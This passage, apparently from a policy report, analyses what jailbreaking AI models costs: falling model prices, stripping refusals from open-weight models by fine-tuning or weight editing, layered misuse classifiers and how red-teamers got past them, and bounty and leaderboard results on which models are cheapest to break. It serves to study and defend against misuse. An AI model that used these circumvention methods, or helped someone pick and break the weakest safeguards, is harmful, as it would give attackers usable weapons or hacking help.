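An attacker who uses AI instead of skilled people also benefits as AI gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Their estimate, for the research group Epoch AI, uses five benchmarks in maths, science and games. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks these benchmarks from 2023.

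Suppose an attacker spends $14,200 on its own model use to carry out an attack, and the defence doesn't change. If that cost falls 13-fold each year, the same attack will cost about $1,090 after one year and $84 after two. These figures depend heavily on the rate of decline, which varies between tasks.

| Yearly fall in price | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold | $3,020 | $640 |
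| 7-fold (slowest on games) | $2,030 | $290 |
| 13-fold (overall) | $1,090 | $84 |
| 19-fold (fastest on maths) | $750 | $39 |

The price of reaching a given score also falls faster at first, at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it and 4.7-fold a year two years later. An attack that already runs on older, cheap models will therefore get cheaper more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reviews earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. None of these estimates measures the price of a jailbreak. If the developer improves the defence, the attacker may also need a newer model whose price hasn't yet fallen.

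Much of the 13-fold fall comes from cheaper models reaching scores that once required expensive ones. An attacker can switch to a cheaper model to write the attacks, but someone who wants help from Astra still has to pay to query Astra. OpenAI can keep or raise the price of those queries, and can also limit how many an account may send.

Suppose half of the $14,200 pays for the attacker's own models, and the other half pays for replacement accounts and queries to the target. After two years, the cost of the attacker's models has fallen from $7,100 to $42. If the other costs haven't changed, the attack still costs $7,142. In this case, cheaper attacker models can reduce the total by no more than half.

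### Newer models that are harder to break

Some developers have made their models more robust even as attackers have improved. When Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack successive OpenAI models in the contest scenarios, its average success rate per attempt fell steadily, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. On one especially difficult class of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.1 withstood 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9%.

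GPT-5.6 also withstood all the human-written attacks from the contest, apart from one grading error, but these were static attacks written for earlier models. On attacks and settings that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6's robustness ranged from just over 50% to 89%. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, so its low success rate is weak evidence about refusals.

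*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that 140 hand-written prompt injection attempts all failed against leading models operating a web browser. A simple reinforcement learning attacker also failed, but it had at most five queries for each combination of task and attack template. The paper warns against concluding that such attackers can't work, and a better-trained attacker with many more queries might well succeed.

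These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from capability. GPT-5.6 is more capable than GPT-5.1, but OpenAI also trained it on attacks from GPT-Red. The attacker started from GPT-5.5, so it may also have been weaker than its newest target. Claude 4 Sonnet gave top-scoring answers to 2.9% of Hagendorff and colleagues' requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 71.4%. The two companies' safety training is a more likely reason for that gap than capability.

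Separating the effects of capability and safety training would require models of different capability with the same safety training, and versions of one model with different amounts of safety training. Panfilov and colleagues considered giving all their target models the same safety training, but decided it would be too expensive and wouldn't represent the models that companies release.

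## Experiments on models whose weights are public

Panfilov and colleagues first retrained their attacker models so that they would not refuse to attack. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model, which also lacks most of the limits that protect a closed model. The attacker runs the model on their own or rented computers, so there is no account to ban, no classifier to evade and nobody watching the failed attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that developers can never fix or withdraw a model once its weights are public.

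Once a model's weights are public, the only safeguards left are those the developer built into the weights, namely the refusal training and any gaps in the model's knowledge. Cost also limits attackers, but only weakly. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, needs data-centre hardware, so attackers who don't have any must rent it.

### What it costs to remove refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. They used the service through which OpenAI let customers retrain the model on their own data. Even ordinary, harmless training data weakened refusals, though less. Because GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, OpenAI could at least screen what customers uploaded, whereas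 a developer that publishes weights can't screen the data others use to retrain them.

The price for a large 2026 model is higher but still small. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the breakdown, with 50 trials for each variant.

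| Technique | GLM-5.3 complied | Available against Claude through Anthropic's interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming that the attack is an authorised exercise | 64% | Yes, but Claude refused |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning | 92% | No |
| Editing the weights to remove refusal | 100% | No |

Anthropic reports that none of these attacks succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on. Only the first row compares how well the two models refuse, because the other techniques need access that Claude's users don't have. That difference in access matters just as much to an attacker choosing between the models.

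Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400, to edit GLM-5.3's weights, according to Vonk. Afterwards the model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. Few attackers will pay even that, because modified copies, which the developer cannot patch, were online within days of the model's release.

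Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has no such interest, found that people often don't need to remove the refusals at all. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested the previous version on 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused.

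Safety training in other open-weight models also did little to stop testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, so the testers tried again. CAISI says its results are a lower bound on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2, because it used only prompts and left the model's refusal training in place.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

To make refusals harder to remove, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated retraining attacks while they trained a model, and adjusted its weights so that the attacks would fail. They also used this method to restrict knowledge useful for weapons. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) calls it the first method to prove robust under the paper's own rigorous red-teaming.

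Claims that a safeguard survives retraining are weak when they rest only on the tests in the paper that proposed it. Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues re-examined such claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to how the retraining ran could undo protection that had looked durable. The designers had tested against too narrow a set of attacks, as had the designers of the image-recognition defences that Carlini had earlier helped to break. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks still defeat defences of this kind.

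A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about these threats, more than ten times as much as earlier defences added after the main training had withstood. The filtering did not visibly harm unrelated abilities.

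It is worth working out what 300 million tokens means as an attacker budget. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which comes to

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A modern data-centre GPU might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the job takes about nine hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's figures, that costs less than $20, so computing is no obstacle for a model of this size. Getting the text is harder, because the attacker has to find 300 million tokens of relevant material, about 2,500 books' worth, and know that it is relevant. This is a real obstacle for a novice but much less of one for a team of biologists.

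Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. An attacker who already has the right documents can therefore get help understanding and applying them. Filtering removes the model's usefulness only to someone who doesn't know what to look for, who is close to the novice in the companies' frameworks.

Filtering training data supports one of Google DeepMind's two kinds of safety case, the argument that a model is unable to do the harmful task. It therefore suits open-weight models better than refusal training, which an attacker can remove. But filtering suits biology better than hacking, because hacking relies on general reasoning about code that programmers also need from the model.

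### Testing the worst case before release

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can retrain the model as an attacker would and see how dangerous the result is. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both areas.

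OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could retrain the model to the High capability level, which was one of two questions behind the decision to release it. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the company's own training methods, which it calls "field-leading", hadn't done so. This is a strong test because few attackers could match OpenAI's skill and equipment. However, the result may not hold as training methods improve, since the weights stay public.

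The other question was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI found that on most of its tests another open model already scored at or near the same level. This standard gets easier to meet as more models come out. Suppose each new release adds 3% to the best open model's ability. Every developer can truthfully say that its contribution is marginal, yet after 24 releases the ability has doubled. Only a fixed limit, such as the High level in OpenAI's first question, would stop this gradual increase.

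Few other developers seem to run such tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing what their models could do after someone removed the safeguards.

Since then Z.ai has at least delayed a release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security partners access. Baptista and Chen list the protections as screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and refusal training. Someone who runs the downloaded weights can leave out the screening and monitoring, and Anthropic removed nearly all of the refusal training for $4,400. Two weeks of hardening was therefore unlikely to achieve much. Such a delay would be more useful for deciding whether to publish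 the weights at all.

Governments have begun to test open models too. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, was published on July 23. The Chinese company Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by July 27. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of a simulated attack on a company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

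That assessment tested the model roughly as Moonshot had built it. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss to be better at hacking, but nobody did the same with Moonshot's model, so the assessment doesn't show the worst case. AISI says its own tests probably underestimate open models slightly for a similar reason.

### How far behind the open models are

An open-weight model without refusals limits what any closed model's safeguards can achieve. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success without AI, 6% with the best open model, and 10% with the best closed model if its safeguards fail. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would lower the chance only to 6%, not 2%, because the attacker can download the open model instead.

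How much the safeguards prevent therefore depends on the gap between the two models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score on a broad index that a publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI also uses a broad index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can finish, while AISI and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, look only at hacking.

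| Source | Ability compared | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Average from January 2026, published in May | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Estimate in a September 2026 report | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

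The hacking figures matter more for misuse than the general ones, but they differ somewhat. Vonk reports that CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, while Barry puts it six or seven months behind. The trend is also unclear. AISI found that the gap had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

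Public benchmarks may also overstate the ability of open models. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. If developers tune their models to well-known tests, or the questions leak into the training data, the true gap is wider than three or four months.

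Even so, a gap of half a year is short. If open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones in hacking, someone will be able to download a model comparable to Astra in March or April 2027. Astra's safeguards will prevent little after that, even if they have worked until then. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

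Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly, managed 56. CAISI, which gives credit for partial exploits and counts the best of three attempts, scored GLM-5.3 at 61% on the same benchmark and the best US model at 100%. GLM-5.3 had therefore nearly caught up with Mythos Preview but still trailed newer closed models.

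None of this measures the lag in biology. AISI says its hacking results shouldn't be used to infer other capabilities, and a developer that filtered its training data could leave its open model much further behind on weapons than on code. GLM-5.2 shows little sign of that, since it answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the US models CAISI tested.

Open models can also be cheaper. At advertised prices, one full run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. An attacker who needs only the abilities models had last winter can save money and doesn't have to get accounts.

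### Practising where nobody is watching

Open models can also help people attack closed ones, since an attacker can refine a jailbreak on a downloaded model before trying it on a monitored account. Some of Andriushchenko and colleagues' attacks on Claude transferred from other models.

Such transfer is unreliable, and only 12% of Jain and colleagues' replays against new targets worked. But an attacker may need only one success. If each finished attack had an independent 12% chance of working, 20 of them would give an attacker a 92% chance of at least one success, and the first success would take about eight attempts on average. A strict limit of 30 flagged attempts wouldn't stop such an attacker.

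However, the 12% is a poor guide to jailbreaks of a full commercial system, because Jain and colleagues replayed prompt injections and used only closed models. An attacker practising on a downloaded model can't rehearse against Astra's or Anthropic's classifiers, which exist only on the companies' servers. Safeguards outside the model are therefore likely to hold up better than refusals against this kind of preparation.

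### The case for releasing weights anyway

Open weights have large benefits, whatever one thinks of the risk. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, and a model that no company can change or discontinue. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Restricting the most capable general models needn't affect small, specialised ones like these.

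The research argument for releasing weights applies to larger models too. Nearly everything researchers have learned about where refusal is represented inside a model came from open weights. AISI's work on model transparency also partly depends on them. Without them, outsiders could check a company's account of its safety training only if the company gave them access.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools for defence, rather than a few closed-model companies deciding who gets them. This argument has some merit, since small organisations are the least likely to get vetted access to closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's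 chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The evidence on software updates supports Papadatos. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received them. Firefox's developers could ship fixes faster, but that wouldn't help the barely maintained systems that worried Zhuo and colleagues.

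## Outside tests of deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far left out the classifiers and monitoring around a commercial assistant. AISI tests the whole system by attacking it while those layers are running, with the companies' cooperation. Anthropic has also paid outsiders to attack its classifiers. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has run one set of attacks on models from four companies.

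### How long experts need

AISI's red team measures robustness by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes to break and the later one took more than seven hours.

On the earlier system, 10 minutes was enough to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public, but for the later system the tester had to invent one. This is an improvement, because a novice can copy a published jailbreak but would need far longer than an expert to invent one. However, the ratio of the two times doesn't show how much harder invention has become, because nobody measured how long it would have taken to invent a new attack on the earlier system.

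AISI doesn't name the two systems or say whether one company made both. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as one "between model generations", but part of it could be a difference between developers, and such differences are large. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, gives rough times for several comparisons in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

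| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

Companies have put most of their effort into preventing biological misuse, and some run extra models that monitor only for it. A strict filter would also block fewer legitimate uses in biology than in other subjects. Protection is uneven even within a single subject, and AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

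AISI attributes the progress to this kind of investment and not to models getting smarter. In a contest it ran with the security firm Gray Swan, a model's score on a graduate-level science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger link between capability and robustness, but their attackers were AI models, whereas the contest's were people. Davies accepts that more capable models tend to be a bit more robust, but the effect is small next to a 40-fold difference.

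By the time the report came out in December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems' answers to forbidden requests were about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

AISI has since done the same to a 2026 model, GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the team had got hacking help from the newest ChatGPT in about six hours, apparently in the same test. Jailbreaking the model that Davies described in 2025 had taken about 10 minutes for requests outside biology, so OpenAI seems to have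 extended its stronger protection to hacking.

By November 23, 2026, AISI had listed no newer study of this kind, so there is no comparable time for Astra. The newest outside figures, from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measure the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, it was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. These figures can't be converted into hours because a single success isn't a universal jailbreak. It also isn't clear whether all the companies' outer layers were running during the tests.

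### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic calls its misuse classifiers Constitutional Classifiers. The constitution is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which might allow questions about household chemicals but forbid questions about chemical weapons. An AI model writes many example conversations from this list, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. If the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without modifying the main model.

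In the first version, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, one classifier checked the user's request. Another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through.

Before publishing, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying over two months, and nobody succeeded. But the version they tested refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical one. In February 2025 it invited the public to attack that version for a week, with eight questions. About 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The first test was therefore a poor guide to how well the more practical version would hold up.

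*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. The Anthropic team first attacked the old design again and found that people could get past it by scattering a request through harmless material or by having the model disguise its answer. Disguised answers got through because the output classifier saw the answer without the request. Glukhov and colleagues had proved in 2023 that a filter that sees only the answer can't reliably catch coded answers. The new design uses an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request.

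This was more robust but used 50% more compute, so the team reduced the compute needed in two steps. First, they had a small classifier screen every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. It is acceptable for the small classifier to be oversensitive, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Later, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which adds almost no compute because it uses activations that the model already computes.

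In the final system, the probe screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the larger classifier's mistakes than a second external classifier's did.

Anthropic tested each design with paid red-teamers, whose maximum earnings ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. In the table, a high-risk jailbreak got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. A universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight. The last two columns give the amount of computation each design used relative to the old design and the share of real traffic it refused.

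| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, universal | Computing | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small and large classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and large classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier and about a twenty-ninth as much as the old design. Sharma and colleagues reported a 23% overhead for the first version, so if the old design in this table had about the same overhead, the new one adds less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The lower overhead and fewer refusals make a developer much more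 likely to leave the system on for all users.

The robustness result is weaker evidence. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to discover. At the old design's rate of 13 in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 on average. If successes occurred at random at that rate, the chance of finding one or none would still be 12%. The final system is probably more robust than the old design, but these figures can't show that it is more robust than the design immediately before it, whose rate would have produced 1.7 on average.

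The zeros in the table also depend on who was attacking. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier design, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty's 569,000 attempts did not reveal that such jailbreaks were possible. In February 2026, AISI reported Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that also evaded Anthropic's classifiers in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

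Anthropic also learned that ordinary software bugs can act as jailbreaks. If a bug lets some conversations skip a classifier, the classifier gives no protection in those conversations, even if it worked perfectly in the laboratory. This is a good reason to test the deployed product as well as its parts.

### One set of attacks for four companies

AISI doesn't usually say how long each company's model took to break, and Anthropic's bounties cover only Anthropic's models. In July, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared named models for FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They tested Claude Fable 5, which the US government had earlier restricted access to, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, all through the companies' normal APIs.

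The researchers collected 67 known jailbreak techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them so that blocking the published wording wouldn't stop them. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

The researchers tested attacks on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests with little innocent use, and the other half were more general but plainly harmful. The researchers called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the goals in at least one area. To save money, they tried each attack on eight goals per area, then 24, and ran the full 72 only if it had worked on at least half the goals in both earlier rounds.

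| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 are what the researchers spent on random attacks against each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. An expert red-teamer did far better, and more than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok, although they weren't designed specifically for it. The expert mostly exploited the same weak areas as the random search, but left out techniques that don't help.

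Testers did not break either of the weaker models in biology. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that a $58 attack on Grok worked in every area, but the technical report found no universal biological jailbreak for Grok. Ten of the expert's biological attacks had worked on the earlier Grok 4.3. None of the ten worked on Grok 4.5, but it did no better in the other areas, which fits AISI's finding that companies protect biology first.

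Separate filters may be the reason. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, Grok's and Gemini's systems blocked from 81% to at least 97% of the biological ones before the model wrote anything. Gemini's system blocked almost none in the other areas, while Fable 5's blocked every request in every area. But GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked few chemical requests at this stage, yet the model withstood every chemical attack, so later layers or its refusal training must have stopped them.

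The biology result is also less certain than it looks. Three automated checks decided whether an answer counted as a success, and in biology they missed 33% of the answers that people judged to be real jailbreaks. If they missed a third of successes at random, an attack that worked on all 72 goals would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses probably aren't random, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass, but some attacks on Grok 4.5 or Gemini may have worked well enough in biology to qualify as universal without being counted.

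This problem hardly affects the two strong models. People checked 200 random answers from those models' predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real jailbreaks.

FAR.AI uses the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A developer meets it if no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably gets usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that other companies have described publicly and already run, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and probes on its activations. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails is open to attacks that competitors already know how to stop, so the standard can help a government decide which systems to buy.

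### Where the $14,200 comes from

Dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found doesn't work when nobody has found any. Timm and colleagues therefore use a second method, which estimates what an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak would have to spend. The attacker takes attacks from the pool in random order, tries each on eight requests, and tests the promising ones on 103 requests in all, enough to be fairly confident that an attack is reliable. The expected cost is

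cost = c · [ 8 + s · (103 − 8) ] · (N / W) · R

where *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of attacks that pass the first check, N is the number of attacks in the pool, and W is roughly the number of those that are universal. R is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and larger if they are variations on one idea.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of attacks pass the first check, 20 of the 1,000 attacks are universal, and R is 1. Testing an attack then takes 12.75 attempts on average, which costs about $1.28. The attacker has to test 50 attacks to find a universal one, so the total is about $64.

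If none of the attacks is universal, W is zero and the calculated cost is infinite, even though a few of the millions of untested combinations may work. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal, 1,000 random ones would still have a 5% chance of all failing. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below about three in 1,000, and they set W to 3. In the example, the attacker would then try at least 333 attacks on average and spend at least $425. The same calculation with the study's real costs gives the $14,200.

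Since W is fixed at 3, the bound is about a third of the cost of going through the whole pool. It therefore depends heavily on how much testing FAR.AI did, and ten times as many failed attacks would have raised it tenfold even if the model were no more robust. The report also gives the same $14,200 for all 12 combinations of model and area that held, including Grok's biology, although the companies charge different prices. The figure is best read as the limit of what this test could measure.

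More importantly, the bound applies only to an attacker who draws from this pool. The researchers left out all adaptive methods, which change an attack in response to the target's answers, because running such a search against each model would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can work especially well on the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The strong results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore cover only static attackers.

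GPT-5.5 shows how much adapting attacks can matter. FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks on it at the end of June and found no universal jailbreak in any area. AISI's experts, who could adapt their attacks, had found one for hacking that spring, apparently in about six hours. At $200 an hour, a rate chosen only for illustration, their labour would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the $14,200 lower bound FAR.AI gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison isn't clean, because OpenAI may have fixed the weakness before FAR.AI's test and the two groups used different requests. Still, $14,200 seems unlikely to be the minimum for a skilled attacker.

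### Attackers can choose the weakest model

Someone who wants help with an attack doesn't care which company provides it. If several models are capable enough, the attacker pays only the lowest price among them:

price of help = the lowest cost of jailbreaking any model that can do the task

One developer with weak safeguards can undo much of what the others achieve, because an attacker can choose whichever capable model is cheapest to break. If all four models FAR.AI tested can do the task, the attacker pays $58, the cost of breaking Grok. That price would stay the same if Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to break. If SpaceXAI raised Grok's robustness to Fable 5's level, the attacker would move to Gemini and pay $278. The price would rise above $14,200 only if Google also raised Gemini's robustness to that level.

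The answer also depends on the kind of harm. The table uses FAR.AI's second method, so its figures are higher than the averages above.

| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 | $102 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 | $136 |
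| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 | $164 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | $206 |

All four models held in biology, so a static attacker gains nothing there by switching between them. But attackers can also use other models. *Security Stress Test* (2026), an earlier FAR.AI study, found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every area it tested, including biology. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model still worked without changes. An attacker can therefore get any task within that model's ability done, including biological ones, for close to the cost of running it.

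The argument depends on what "capable enough" means. Open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, so an attacker can't use DeepSeek for a task that only the newest closed models can do, and has to break Fable 5 or a similar model instead. Strong safeguards on the best models can therefore give defenders a few months to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", but they can't keep attackers from using abilities that weaker models already have.

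Real attackers would probably pay somewhat more than the lowest price on average, because they may not know which model is weakest, and each company they try gets a chance to notice them. A weaker model may also do the same task less well, so some attackers would pay more for better help. But FAR.AI's ranking is public, so attackers can use it to find the weakest model. FAR.AI limited the harm by giving the companies its full results before publication and withholding details of the attacks that worked. The prices are from July, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced their tested models.

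### Hours, dollars and what they miss

Davies calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". It is measured from the start of the test, so it leaves out the years the tester spent learning to find jailbreaks and any techniques they already had. A beginner would take much longer than seven hours, while someone who already had a suitable jailbreak would take almost no time.

FAR.AI's dollar figures similarly cover the queries but not the work of collecting 67 techniques and building a program to combine them. Timm and colleagues say that for an attacker without their tools, the figures show only which models are harder to break. The figures also depend on the method. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, the launch post gives $24 per jailbreak, which is the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The second method gives $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the quick first check. These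 figures span a 40-fold range for the same model and the same kind of harm, which is a good reason not to use any one of them in a risk calculation like Clymer and colleagues'.

Tests also mostly leave out the cost of getting caught. Anthropic gave its red-teamers special access, and they used it to make 198,000 attempts against the final system. A criminal who did the same would also have to pay for replacement accounts, so in this respect the tests understate the cost of an attack.

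Undisclosed attacks can make a system look more secure than it is. A bounty programme counts only the jailbreaks that people submit. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak might keep it for later or sell it to someone offering more than $35,000. FAR.AI held back some attacks, and AISI keeps the details of its own private. "No universal jailbreak found" therefore means only that none of these testers reported one.

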